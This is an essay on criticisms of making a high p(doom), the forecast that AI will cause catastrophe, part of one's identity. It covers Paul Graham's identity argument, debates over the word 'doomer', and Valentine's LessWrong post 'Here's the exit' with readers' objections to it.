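# Doom as identity: critiques of building a self around a high p(doom)

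## How a forecast about AI became a group label

Some people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a catastrophe have been told, often by friends and colleagues who share the worry, that the expectation has become part of who they are and that this harms their thinking and their health. The best-known statement of this criticism is "Here's the exit", a November 2022 post by a writer called Valentine, which argues that doom talk works like an addiction. A plainer form of the criticism concerns the words "p(doom)" and "doomer", and how a number that people offered as a forecast came to show which group they belonged to.

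P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A doomer is someone with a high p(doom), though people disagree on how high it must be, and the label is often hostile. Identity here means treating a belief as part of who one is and which group one belongs to, so that giving it up would harm one's sense of self or relationships. Whether a forecast is correct doesn't depend on a person's motives or state of mind, so it helps to ask separately whether it is right, why the person holds it, and how holding it affects them.

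### Where the number came from

Much of the early discussion of AI risk took place on LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Yudkowsky had earlier co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI risk. The people who gather around the forum and its aim of clearer reasoning call themselves rationalists, and many of them also live or work in or near Berkeley. They like to put probabilities on their beliefs, so it was natural for them to ask each other for a probability of doom.

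Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay that rejects the idea of putting a number on the chance of doom, traces the term "p(doom)" to an inside joke among rationalists in the late 2000s. Suspicion about motives already appears in one early use, a 2010 LessWrong comment in which Tim Tyler mockingly advised anyone curious about "p(DOOM)" not to consult an organisation that wanted their money to save the world.

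For April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post known as "Death With Dignity". The post was framed as a joke, but Yudkowsky has since repeated in earnest its claim that humanity will very probably fail to make superhuman AI safe. Yudkowsky concluded that people working on the problem should aim to improve terrible odds a little and count each improvement as "dignity", measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of its not happening, so a rise from 1% to 2% roughly doubles them, which adds about one bit on a base-2 scale. A rise from 50% to 67% adds the same amount, so work can count for a lot even while success remains very unlikely.

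Readers were divided over the post. One wrote that seeing it so strongly upvoted "makes me feel like I'm going crazy". Another said it had finally convinced them to try to solve the problem themselves, and a third expected it to do some people psychological harm. These comments show that some members worried early on about the forecast's effect on people, apart from whether it was true, though a few comments under one post are thin evidence of a whole community's mood. In June Yudkowsky followed the post with "A List of Lethalities", a catalogue of reasons to expect failure.

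The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprints a thread in which Yudkowsky attacks the habit of quoting p(doom). Yudkowsky spent two decades telling people to stop trading "timelines" (forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability) at parties, and complains that they found p(doom) to trade instead. Yudkowsky objects that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world, and that a useful figure would depend on what humanity does. There is also a social objection, that the number actually serves "as some sort of weird astrological sign". A LessWrong user called Orthonormal replied that p(doom) was a predictable outgrowth of "Death With Dignity", Yudkowsky's April 2022 post. Yudkowsky answered that the earlier post was about changes in the odds and never gave an absolute figure. Orthonormal can't be entirely right about the origin, since the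 term is older and a commenter on the reprint remembered people in the Bay Area annoyingly asking for the number before then.

### From a conclusion to a trait

The theory behind the complaint about identity comes from the programmer and investor Paul Graham, and was not originally about AI. In *Keep Your Identity Small*, Graham (2009) asked why online threads about religion and politics go so badly when threads about baking do not. He argues that the participants' identities are at stake. He rejects the explanation that religious and political questions have no definite answers, because some political questions do, such as what a new policy will cost, and threads about them go just as badly. A dispute about a battle turns partisan if citizens of the warring countries join in, but a dispute about a Bronze Age battle does not, because nobody today knows which side to take. Graham concludes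 that if people can't think clearly about whatever has become part of their identity, they should let as little into it as possible.

Graham makes an exception for identities such as "scientist", which commit a person to following the evidence but not to any particular belief about where it leads. Graham also warns against assuming that a quarrel driven by identity has no right answer. Programmers fight religious wars over programming languages, yet some languages are better designed than others. Disputes about AI risk can also have a right answer, even when identity drives them.

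The essay is based on observing forums, not on an experiment, and its claim that people can "never" argue fruitfully about their identity is surely too strong. In *Shape Your Identity Or It Will Shape You*, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman agrees that challenging someone's identity can make them defensive, but he thinks identity is unavoidable and that pretending otherwise doesn't solve the problem.

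Ruby, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, applied Graham's idea to AI in a post titled "Some reasons to not say 'Doomer'". Ruby argues that when someone concludes from the evidence that AI will probably go badly, and other people start to call that person a doomer, a conclusion that could change with the evidence now looks like a lasting trait or commitment. Ruby adds that pessimists and optimists already form clusters, because people's beliefs tend to match those of the people around them. A name makes a cluster easy to refer to, and calling some people "doomers" implies that others are "non-doomers", which turns the clusters into camps.

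Ruby expects two kinds of damage. People start discussing each other instead of the evidence, and a person is much easier to dismiss than an argument. Changing one's mind also becomes awkward, since nobody likes to be the odd one out among friends. Ruby admits to having reacted with surprise to someone's unexpected p(doom), in a way that put pressure on the speaker. The reaction involved no insult or threat, but many like it could keep a person from changing their estimate.

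### What "doomer" means, and what to say instead

Ruby had other reasons for dropping the word. Outsiders use it more often than the people it describes do, frequently to mock them, and it sounds like "boomer", as in the dismissive "OK boomer". It is also ambiguous. Ruby had assumed it meant someone with a p(doom) above 80% or so. A quick poll at a party found that meaning and two others: anyone who thinks AI risk is worth worrying about, even at 5%, and a circle of researchers around MIRI, such as Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Evan Hubinger.

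These definitions pick out different people. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans at "more than ten per cent within the next decade". That figure makes Hubinger a doomer by the loosest definition but not by the strictest, unless the risk climbs steeply in later decades. The word "doom" is also ambiguous. *Taboo P(doom)* points out that two people can give the same probability while one imagines AI taking humans apart for their atoms and the other imagines a slow loss of control in which nobody dies.

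Ruby would rather people spelled out what they mean, as in "people who assign 80% or more to doom". Ruby counts the extra length as an advantage because it makes talking about people take more effort. When a short term is unavoidable, Ruby suggests "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned". Commenters saw problems with these suggestions. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender are deeply pessimistic about AI but also fiercely criticize the extinction forecast, so "AI pessimist" would group them with the people they attack. One reader used "doomer" for a set of beliefs, including that AI's power will rise very suddenly, and settled on "MIRI-style pessimist" as a replacement. Another complained that a movement spending millions on a political programme needs a name, and that its members had not agreed on one.

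Labels can also become less insulting over time. Ruby concedes that "Rats", for rationalists, may have begun as an insult and now carries little malice, and "doomer" could change in the same way. To some extent it already has. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* reports that Liron Shapira, who hosts a show called Doom Debates, calls himself a doomer and has a p(doom) of roughly 50%. But this answers only the complaint about rudeness, because a friendly label still marks people as members of a group. Ruby is more relaxed about "rationalist" because membership of that community ought not to depend on any particular prediction about AI, which is close to Graham's exception for scientists.

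### The number as a password

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) calls the term a shibboleth, a password that shows who belongs. People who worry about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses it, and their opponents answer with "doomer". Some of the worried also give a high number to signal membership or start a conversation, which makes it harder to discuss the real probability honestly. Outsiders can then treat the worried as a single group and dismiss them all when one member argues badly. The closest King comes to a documented case is a half-remembered joke about people losing their place in a cuddle pile because their p(doom) was too low. He labels his account "complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter.

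The best reply in the comments is that King has picked the wrong target, because the belief that AI may well kill everyone marks group membership far more strongly than the phrase "p(doom)" and is far easier to mock. Someone who avoids the phrase but says "we could all die" still shows which camp they are in. King answered that most people react to familiar phrases more than to ideas, and that some who reject the label "effective altruist" still give to effective charities. That may well be true of people new to the subject, but avoiding the phrase does little for insiders, whose friends know what they think whatever words they use. If insiders stand to lose something by changing their minds, new vocabulary won't prevent that loss.

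Ana and Ben, two hypothetical people, both put p(doom) at 80%. Ana is an accountant whose friends never discuss AI. Ben works for an AI safety group, lives with colleagues and has defended the figure in public for years. New research then produces findings that are sixteen times as likely in a world that survives as in one that doesn't. That should move anyone starting from 80% to 20%, or from odds of 4 to 1 in favour of doom to 4 to 1 against. Ana lowers her estimate and nothing else in her life changes. Ben would have to explain himself to his housemates and perhaps to his employer. If the identity argument is right, he will look harder for flaws in the research, or go on saying 80% after he has privately stopped believing it.

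The example gives no reason to think 80% is the wrong estimate, and Ben may know far more about AI than Ana does. To tell them apart, one would have to ask what each stands to lose by changing their p(doom), not just what it is.

Ben's move may matter less in practice than it does socially. *Cutting AI Safety down to size* argues that a 5% chance of catastrophe is more than enough reason to try to pause AI, and that going higher generally doesn't change what a person should do. If so, Ben at 20% should support much the same policies as before. The number is more informative at the extremes. Shapira reports that over a third of the guests on Doom Debates either dispute the question or answer below 10% or above 90%, and that their answers often explain their views on policy.

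### The same argument about everyone else

An investor who has said 1% on many stages, and whose friends think the whole subject silly, would lose standing by changing the number, just as Ben would. To reach 20%, the investor would need evidence about 25 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Graham's argument applies to beliefs that have become part of a person's identity, and a low number can become part of it as easily as a high one. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* says that people with a high number often recommend ignoring those with a low one, and the reverse.

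*In partial defence of p(doom)*, whose author is at about 80%, recommends asking people for their p(doom) as a quick way to find out where they stand. The author says an employee of an AI company who answers below 1% is probably unfamiliar with the arguments, or "maybe dumb in some ways". The post also concedes that p(doom) may make people unwilling to hold or share beliefs that others around them don't. Anyone who knows that a low number may be read as ignorance or stupidity has a reason to keep it quiet.

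Outsiders use psychological explanations too. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, offered one in "The Psychology of AI Doom," published in the company's newsletter, *The Batch*, at Halloween 2024. Ng lists incentives for raising the alarm: companies can push for rules that burden their competitors, founders can impress investors with the power of a dangerous product, and frightening claims attract attention. He also describes how people can escalate their warnings without calculating the benefits. Someone makes a mild statement about danger, gets praise for it and makes a stronger one, then keeps going to stay consistent with past statements.

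Some of this is plausible, and the slide resembles what Ruby, a member of the community, feared. But each mechanism has a counterpart on the other side. Companies that sell AI benefit when people are calm about it, sceptics also win approval from their audiences, and people who have called the danger science fiction also have a reason to stay consistent. In the letter's subtitle, Ng asks why well-informed people worry about "unrealistic dangers", which assumes the forecast is wrong before explaining why anyone believes it. To his credit, Ng admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, discloses his sympathy for open-source AI, and says that arguments about substance should carry the most weight.

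### Does a high number still mark out a group?

Expecting AI to destroy humanity was an unusual opinion when Yudkowsky wrote "Death With Dignity", but it is no longer unusual among poll respondents. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults in late October 2025 how likely various predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% chose very likely and 34% somewhat likely, a total the pollster reports as 53% because of rounding. A September 2026 POLITICO poll, as described by SmarterArticles, found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of the same outcome.

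These answers are less firm than they appear. The October question set no time limit and offered no "not sure" option. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence and 63% that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least about a quarter of the sample must have called both likely. Only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative, fewer than expected it to destroy humanity. Wording also affects the answers. When YouGov asked in 2023 how concerned people were that AI would end the human race, 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned.

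Still, by the loosest definition Ruby heard at that party, most American adults are now doomers, so the word no longer identifies a distinct group. The polls don't measure whether anyone would lose something by answering differently, and most respondents, like Ana, presumably wouldn't. SmarterArticles notes how little they have done about their stated belief, citing a London march in February 2026 that drew some 300 people and that its organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The identity argument might apply to a much smaller set of people, those whose friendships, work or reputation depend on their p(doom), and a national poll can't identify them.

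## "Here's the exit": Valentine's argument that doom talk works like an addiction

Valentine, who wrote "Here's the exit", probably once belonged to that smaller set. On his LessWrong profile, he says that in 2012 he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught workshops on reasoning. By then he had been "actively trying to save the world for about a decade". He left in 2018 to work on his own mind. In 2020 he concluded that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug", and he tried to quit cold turkey.

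The post appeared on 21 November 2022 and drew 178 comments. Valentine dates the worst of his experience to 2015 and 2016, while he was at CFAR. Everything felt "epic" then, and even how CFAR handled workshop rubbish seemed to affect whether humanity would survive the coming decades. At other times he despaired and wondered whether he was relevant. He didn't know how to stop, and says he had to break down first, to the point of "a brush with severe depression and suicide". In 2022 he saw talk of doom growing on LessWrong and expected it to be too intense for some readers, as it had been for him.

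By these dates, Valentine arrived at the diagnosis of addiction about four years after the crisis it explains. People often understand a bad period only after it ends, but they also tend to remember the past in ways that suit their current beliefs. Valentine offers no diary or outside witness to check his memory against.

### How thinking about doom could become a habit

Valentine calls the shared pattern "the Apocalypse Game". He explained in the comments that he had in mind a virtual-reality game whose players have forgotten that they plugged themselves in, not game theory. In his account, addiction keeps people playing. He defines addiction most plainly in *Slack matters more than any outcome*, a follow-up published on 31 December 2022. A person who keeps having some unwelcome experience finds a distraction that takes their mind off it for a while but does nothing about its cause. Each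 time the experience returns, the distraction is a little more tempting, until the person turns to it automatically. One of his examples is his own habit of scrolling through social media when he feels listless and lonely. When he blocked the sites, he got good at disabling the blockers, and Minesweeper became more tempting.

In "Here's the exit," the unwelcome experience is an inner pain, usually some form of fear, that a person feels in the body and finds intolerable. The distraction is intense thought about AI catastrophe. Suppose Ben, the AI safety worker with a p(doom) of 80%, often wakes at night with a tight chest, and did so long before he had heard of AI risk. He opens his laptop and spends two absorbed hours on arguments about timelines, hardly noticing his chest. The next night the tightness is back. After many such nights he takes it for dread about AI, which gives him a reason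 to think about AI even more. AI didn't cause the tightness, so nothing he learns can ease it for long, and the habit gets stronger.

Valentine argues that people can escape from fear by thinking hard, even about something frightening. In his account, hard thinking draws attention away from the body, where the pain is, and so numbs people much as alcohol does. He adds in the comments that some alcoholics seek out situations that upset them in familiar ways, because they know how to control that kind of upset with a drink. A frightening forecast could work the same way for Ben, as a fear he knows how to handle by analysing it.

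The energy for all this comes from the fight-or-flight response, which prepares the body for immediate physical danger by, for example, speeding up the pulse and breathing. Valentine describes two built-in reactions to it. One is activation, the driven and thrilling state in which rubbish collection seemed to matter to the survival of the species. The other is collapse, with thoughts like "It's too much" or "I think maybe we're just doomed". If he is right, Ben's week of frantic work and his week of despair can have the same source, even if the outlook for AI hasn't changed. Valentine also mentions a capacity to hold the energy without doing either, but says people aren't born with it and have to build it.

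The habit also spreads between people. Someone who lets fear drive a conversation alarms the others, who then have more fear to escape from. As they repeat and rework each other's thoughts, the most gripping versions spread furthest. Valentine describes this in terms of memes, ideas that multiply as people copy them, and writes of thoughts that serve "the doomsday meme's survival". He admits that many LessWrong readers will balk at treating memes as living things, but the argument only requires that people pass on whatever holds their attention. Valentine thinks the game works best when the problem always seems just about solvable but major setbacks keep occurring. In his view, Yudkowsky's public pessimism that year made the game more exciting, though he doubts that Yudkowsky consciously intended this. He also cites the recent failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as a case of many people's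 fears becoming entangled, but doesn't explain how.

A gripping story can spread this way whether or not it is true. So if Valentine is right, the popularity of a high p(doom) on LessWrong is weaker evidence that doom is likely than it seems, but it doesn't suggest that doom is unlikely.

### The minutes test

Valentine offers a test for whether someone's fear matches their surroundings. If a person's "emergency mobilization systems" are running in response to an issue, but their survival doesn't depend on actions "on a timescale of minutes", he says they are not perceiving reality accurately, and he calls this a hallucination. He presents the test in the spirit of "feeling rationally", the rationalist ideal that emotions should fit the facts.

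The test works on Ben only if his bodily alarm is a response to AI, rather than to coffee or a row with a housemate. His survival must also not depend on what he does about AI in the next few minutes, which is true of nearly everyone nearly all the time. And the alarm must be appropriate only when there is something urgent to do, which makes it inappropriate for a danger ten years away. The most questionable premise is that the alarm is a kind of perception. A fast pulse can be inaccurate only if it stands for a claim, such as "I am in danger here and now". Someone who thinks a racing heart is merely unhelpful, like hiccups during a speech, can agree that Ben would be better off without it and still deny that he is mistaken about anything.

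The test doesn't depend on p(doom). Ana, the accountant who also puts it at 80%, doesn't fail if she can think about AI with a steady pulse, while an investor who puts it at 1% fails if their heart pounds after reading one alarming article. Valentine is criticising the way a person's body can react in a quiet room as if an attacker were there.

Failing the test doesn't show that someone is addicted, either. A horror film can cause the same alarm in a person with no hidden pain, and perhaps a forecast can too. Valentine needs the story about inner pain to get from Ben's racing heart to his need for distraction, and his evidence for it is introspection and what he has noticed in other rationalists. A steady pulse doesn't rule out addiction, because Valentine thinks the habit works by cutting people off from their bodies, and that they often go blank when they try to look inward. Since the theory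 fits both people who panic about AI and people who feel nothing, it is hard for calm readers to tell whether the post is about them.

### Getting sober

Valentine's remedy is "getting sober", which means dropping the distraction and facing the feeling beneath it until the temptation to escape fades. When thoughts about AI come up, he advises people to pause, notice what is happening in their body for a few seconds, take a breath and then carry on with what they were doing. They can start with plain facts, such as that they are looking at a screen and can feel their feet. He insists that they do this kindly and in small doses, without trying to force the whole feeling into view at once. He warns that the process is slow and that the pain gets stronger at first, as in drug withdrawal. It is also hard to stay away from a drug that one's own mind supplies. For more help he recommends the free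 videos of Irene Lyon, who treats the same problem as one of processing trauma, and he invites readers who find that the videos don't suit them to contact him.

None of this requires Ben to lower his estimate. A commenter worried that sobriety might just mean drifting back to what most people believe, and Valentine answered that he meant only getting off one drug for long enough to stop craving it. After that, he says, people can think usefully again about frightening things. His own example is caffeine. His body still adapts to coffee after three days, but he then goes through withdrawal and no longer feels pulled back, because he has stopped treating tiredness as something he must escape.

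Many readers will want to settle the question of AI before they quit. Valentine expects this and imagines one protesting, "what about the real AI problem?" He replies that the need for an answer comes from the addiction, and he considers that reply complete. The reasoning is that if thinking about AI is the addiction, thinking it through once more before quitting is like an alcoholic having one last drink. He adds in the comments that an alcoholic is badly placed to decide about another drink even when not drunk.

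This may be good advice for someone in the state Valentine remembers from 2016. But the same reply could protect any theory from questions. Ana might ask how dangerous AI is because she has to decide how to spend the next ten years, and wanting an answer doesn't show that she is avoiding anything.

### How much the post claims

Valentine emphasises that he is not denying AI risk, and says the usual arguments for it "might very well be perfectly correct". He mentions economic races to the bottom, in which competitors cut corners because their rivals do, and orthogonality, the thesis that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. He is less careful when he tells readers that AI in particular looks like such a threat because they are smart and are "projecting your inner hell onto the external world". If that were the whole explanation, they would have no good reason to believe in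 the threat. A more charitable reading, which also fits the rest of the post better, is that he is explaining the terror and the fixation, leaving the arguments about AI to be judged separately.

Valentine's easiest claim to accept is that some people are caught in this habit, because a few cases are enough to show it. He offers himself as one, and several commenters recognised themselves too. He says he has seen the same thing in a lot of rationalists, but admits that he has no statistics and no idea how widespread it is.

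He goes much further when he writes that really facing AI risk "isn't what LW is actually about". Examples of individual suffering can't establish that about a whole forum, where both anxious and calm people post and some publish research that others can check. He would need evidence about what the discussions achieve, and he gives none. He also writes that when someone tries to name the game, people dissect the attempt so that they can go on ignoring it. He would therefore see a careful rebuttal as another move in the game.

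He also writes, in what he calls a slight oversimplification, "You cannot meaningfully help with the real thing until you're sober." He thinks that people who try before then make things worse, partly because they alarm others. *Slack matters more than any outcome* adds a more general argument. When people try to force an outcome on something that can adapt, it pushes back, they push harder, and the struggle uses up the "slack", or spare capacity, they need to find a better way. Valentine concludes that nobody can solve AI risk by trying to solve it directly, and he says the same about climate change and war in the Middle East.

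This argument suits some parts of the problem better than others. A company might well resist harder when campaigners attack it, but a mathematical problem doesn't adapt to the people working on it, and a proof is no less valid because a terrified researcher wrote it. In the follow-up, Valentine agrees with Ben Pace, whose comment prompted it, that addiction can drive people to worthwhile achievements, although he would give up some Olympic athletes to get everyone more "psychic breathing room". He also allows that if a brilliant flash of insight led someone to build a friendly AI, that would override "basically everything". Unless fear rules out such insights, "cannot" is too strong. It is much more plausible that fear often makes people worse at this work.

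### From addiction to identity

Valentine writes about a game and an addiction, not about identity. Like Graham, he gives a reason, apart from the evidence, why people find it hard to let go. Graham argues that giving up a belief can mean losing part of your sense of self or your place in a group. Valentine is concerned with a preoccupation, which people struggle to give up because they would then have to face the pain it covered. Ben could lose that preoccupation completely and still believe the probability of doom is 80%.

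He could also have either problem without the other. If he moved to a town where nobody cares about AI and took a job in a bank, changing his mind would do him far less social harm, but he might still wake with a tight chest and reach for the laptop. Or he might stay where he is and sleep soundly, but still be afraid to tell his housemates that his p(doom) had dropped to 20%.

The two problems can also make each other worse. One commenter, who had often used thinking about AI strategy as an escape, said that much of their social security had depended on being the sort of person who did this, so they would have been scared to stop. They very rarely solved the problem by looking inward and fighting the habit directly. Becoming more socially stable in other ways was a basic part of what helped.

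## Objections to "Here's the exit" and Valentine's answers

Several of Valentine's sharpest critics agreed that some people use fear of AI in the way he describes, but disagreed with him about how many do, whether those people must stop before they can be useful, and whether he had made his case fairly. Valentine answered many of them in the comments and conceded more than the tone of his replies suggests.

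### Who the post describes

A commenter called gjm would have welcomed a post that said some people may feel strongly about AI because of a pain unrelated to it, and that helped readers find out whether they were among them. gjm thought it very plausible that such pain drives at least some of the terror. But Valentine made claims about everyone that his own case can't support. He wrote that anyone in terror of the end of the world must be living in an illusion, and that people who feel stressed about AI are hallucinating.

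Other commenters offered themselves as exceptions. One wrote that their inner experience wasn't like this, "Not even a little", and that they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. Another agreed, adding that they much preferred stories about building new things to stories about preventing disaster and were disappointed that reality didn't match this preference. These comments show that a person can have a high p(doom) without the habit Valentine describes, but they don't refute his claim about terror, because neither commenter mentions being terrified.

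A harder case for Valentine is the commenter who understood at age five what death meant, and came to believe that everyone they loved, and eventually the whole universe, was doomed. The belief was at times incapacitating and never felt epic. Valentine argues that thoughts of doom distract people from pain, but for this child those thoughts were the pain, and the child needed distraction from them. The commenter recovered mostly by learning to choose not to think about doom, and later to think about it abstractly without feeling it. Valentine would presumably call that avoidance, but years later the commenter began trying to do something about the problem.

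Several readers accused Valentine of the typical mind fallacy, the assumption that other people's minds work like one's own. He cheerfully told the first reader who didn't fit his description that the post "wasn't written for you", and probably not for a lot of the people there, perhaps most. His advice can still stand, since it only has to help the people it fits. But his reply is much harder to reconcile with his statement that LessWrong isn't really about AI risk. If most members aren't playing the game, it can define the forum only if a frightened minority sets the tone for everyone else, and he doesn't show that it does.

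Valentine's answer also leaves it unclear whether readers are among the people he means. One reader asked whether he thought they had been playing the game too, and what distinguished players from non-players. Another wished they could have found out sooner that the post wasn't for them.

### Whether people have to get sober first

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that decisions driven by deep fear often backfire, and found that paying attention to his body helped him get over his annoyance at the post. But he rejected the choice between getting sober and staying drunk. He expects that people who were still coming to terms with their emotions did almost all the good and important work in history. He gave no examples, but it would be strange if past scientists and campaigners had all dealt with their fears before they started.

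Ngo also thought the remedy could become a fixation. Some people believe that AI will go well only if they keep track of every variable, and others could similarly come to believe that they must process their trauma before doing anything useful. Another commenter had seen this happen to themselves and to several friends. Ngo still thought most rationalists would benefit from moving somewhat in Valentine's direction. He also thought his objection applied better to concrete research than to high-level strategy, which in his view takes up far too much of rationalists' time.

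Valentine called this a straw man. He was asking people to address only the pattern he had described, in which they mistake an inner pain for dread about AI. He wasn't asking anyone to heal completely, and he doubted that complete healing was a coherent idea. He said general work on trauma might miss this pattern, just as it might leave an alcoholic still drinking. He saw "basically no point" in people working on AI risk until they had dissolved the pattern, or could at least watch it start and reliably stop it from steering them. Ngo objected that this narrower demand was still all or nothing.

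Valentine replied that people who haven't seen through an illusion can't consciously take part in reality, which struck him as almost a tautology. But useful work may not require that kind of awareness. Suppose Ben, the AI safety worker who wakes with a tight chest, gets up at three in the morning to escape the feeling and finds an error in a colleague's safety test. The error is real regardless of why he got up. Valentine says that everything such a person does is "at least partly" a distraction, so the other part could be useful. Elsewhere in the thread, he grants that some projects don't require this kind of self-knowledge.

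Ngo and Valentine are fairly close in practice. Ngo wants people to notice when fear is driving a decision and correct for it, and Valentine accepts something similar as long as they can do it reliably. They disagree about whether Ben should keep working while he learns to do this. Ngo is more convincing here, at least for work that other people can check. Fear seems more likely to distort Ben's choice of what to work on, where nobody can quickly tell him he is wrong, so Valentine's warning deserves more weight there.

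### The complaint about manipulation

The commenter TekhneMakre accused Valentine of writing in a "gaslighty" way, meaning that he was trying to disarm readers' critical responses so that they would accept his view. TekhneMakre meant the word to name a technique and asked for a less insulting one. They allowed that the technique might sometimes help someone already in the grip of a hostile story, but warned that the person could end up with a new story that someone else had pressed on them.

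Valentine denied doing this. He said he didn't care whether people accepted his view and was only showing it to those who wanted to try it on. He acknowledged that, by LessWrong's standards, critics were right to point out weaknesses in his claims and tone. He said he had written the post to offer trapped people a way out, not to present a rigorous model. When TekhneMakre suggested an explicit warning at the top about who the post was for and what it would try to do to them, Valentine agreed that this might have turned some readers away early and helped the rest relax. TekhneMakre objected that this treated the critics' tension as the problem when the fault might lie in the post. They had also offered to point out particular sentences, but Valentine had declined.

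Duncan Sabien went through particular sentences in a long review, which won a $50 prize according to *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, the announcement of the site's yearly look back at older posts. Sabien accepted the core message, that a false story may be giving people a sense of purpose while yanking them around through their panic, and thought many LessWrong readers needed to hear it, perhaps with a shock. But Sabien found the delivery full of "little manipulations". In Sabien's reading, Valentine makes himself look brave by announcing at the start that he is about to do something rude. He assumes that people are playing a game when he says he respects their right to keep playing. And when he suggests that a point may be too opaque for readers "just yet", he implies that anyone who disagrees will come to agree if they keep listening.

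Some of this is uncharitable, because a writer can say he respects other people's choices and mean it. The last example is more serious, because Valentine also treats questions and rebuttals as part of the addiction, which leaves readers who take all this seriously with no way to tell him he has misjudged them.

The most telling complaint about the post's delivery came from a commenter who shared much of Valentine's outlook. They work with trauma and the body, limit the time they spend on AI risk, and see clients outside the field partly to stay grounded. Skimming the post made them feel awful and helpless. They thought it taught readers to distrust themselves and follow a rigid rule, which was the habit it argued against. They stopped reading because they consider feeling bad a good enough reason to stop. Other readers were grateful, including one who wished they'd had the post while "spiraling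 really badly" in 2018.

"Here's the exit" did poorly in LessWrong's final vote on the posts of 2022. Valentine's profile shows that the post earned 100 points in the site's ordinary voting and received five reviews, which made it eligible for the final vote. In that vote, 333 people judged 168 posts, and *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists the 161 with positive scores. "Here's the exit" isn't among them, so it must have finished at zero or below. Yudkowsky's "A List of Lethalities" and "Death With Dignity", both part of the wave of pessimism that had worried Valentine, took first and second place.

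His follow-up, *Slack matters more than any outcome*, came 94th. Ben Pace had asked for that post, ideally in a less "psychoactive" style, and said that his agreement with its central claim swung between 20% and 80% as he thought about it. The plainer style may have helped, but the two posts also make different claims, so we can't tell from the scores how much. The scores also don't measure whether Valentine's diagnosis is right, since members were voting on how good or important each post was. One commenter polled readers in the thread on whether the post matched their own experience. This was a poor way to find out how common the habit is, because only people who had read some way into an argument about the post would have seen the poll.

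### An argument that fits any worry

One angry reader thought Valentine's essay could be modified to attack anything people care about. Another wrote a baseball version, in which a Red Sox fan is addicted to suffering, their body is signaling them to stop, and any reason they give for disagreeing comes from the addiction. The commenter called this a fully general counterargument, meaning one that works equally well against every position and so gives us no information about any of them.

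Valentine's best answer was already in the post, which doesn't deny AI risk. If he is only describing a bad way to hold a belief, it doesn't matter that the description fits many beliefs, just as advice for alcoholics can apply to both whisky and wine. One commenter gave the example of two people they knew with similar fears about the environment. The commenter suspected that both were anxious for other reasons and that environmentalism hid this from them. It let them see themselves as caring, big-picture people and gave them an endless supply of upsetting news, so they never thought of seeing a doctor. The commenter agreed that the environment was a real problem but didn't think it was the cause of their suffering at the time.

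The baseball objection is much stronger against Valentine's habit of treating disagreement as a symptom. Calling the fan's reasons an addiction doesn't answer them, and the same goes for someone's reasons for fearing AI.

His rule about minutes is just as general, since it covers alarm about any danger that isn't immediate. A commenter tested it with the example of a person locked in a room who will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit code, so there are 100,000 combinations. At one a second, the prisoner would need about 28 hours to try them all, and half that on average to find the right one.

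Suppose thirst would kill the prisoner after three days. They have 72 hours for a job that takes at most 28, so they could sleep, rest their hands and still get out. Losing any one minute won't kill them, but they will die if they keep putting the job off, so they should start soon. Panic won't help, though, because a pounding heart is useful for fighting or running, not for trying codes, and a frightened prisoner is more likely to lose count and skip the right one. Another commenter defended Valentine along these lines, arguing that the prisoner needs to focus resolutely on solving the problem.

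So the rule still works as practical advice, because a body braced for attack is usually no help against a danger that will take days or years to play out. It fails as a test of whether someone sees the world accurately, since a panicking prisoner can be completely right about the door, the water and the time left. It also gives no reason to delay. The prisoner knows that the search will succeed and how long it will take. People who work on AI risk know neither, so it is harder for them to work out how much time they can safely spend resting.

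### What people recognised in themselves

Anna Salamon, who co-founded CFAR with Valentine, had met many people who struggled with that question. Over 12 years she talked with what she calls "small hundreds" of people who were starting to take seriously Singularity scenarios, in which AI far beyond human ability transforms or ends human life. She guesses that the process is often even more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some people stopped believing that they were allowed rest or free time. They might agonise over buying a hot cocoa because the money could now go towards something important, or sit on a beach only because it was on their to-do list. In a comment on her account, Kaj Sotala reported going through most of these disruptions and eventually overcoming them.

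One participant in the thread under Valentine's post cited Salamon's account as a description of people caught in the fear game, but at least some of these cases have a simpler explanation. *Examples of some common ways that people sometimes find Singularity scenarios disorienting*, an earlier LessWrong comment that makes the same comparison with religion, attributes much of the trouble to "bucket errors", in which a person learns something true and confuses it with something false. Someone might realise that God is a poor explanation for fossils and conclude that they may no longer treat their friends' lives as meaningful. Similarly, a person could conclude from a high p(doom) that they must never buy cocoa. They could make that mistake without any hidden pain, and they can correct it without changing their forecast. Salamon also thinks such scenarios can disorient people simply because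 they are so unfamiliar.

Other commenters did recognise Valentine's account in their own lives. One said it had a lot in common with how they used to operate, and that his advice would have helped both their wellbeing and their effect on the world, though they still think AI may kill everyone. Another had come to the community at a vulnerable time and suffered severe clinical distress, fixated on ideas they met there. They didn't blame rationalist culture for it, but warned that some of the ideas could help set off a psychotic breakdown in someone already in agony. One reader had drowned out their own thoughts by taking in large amounts of information, rather than by thinking hard.

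The commenter whose social security had depended on being someone who worried about AI strategy also described how they stopped ruminating. They noticed that their overall approach to life was hurting them and set themselves strict limits, which they compared to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. They said that being able to stop was an important step towards making real progress on AI risk.

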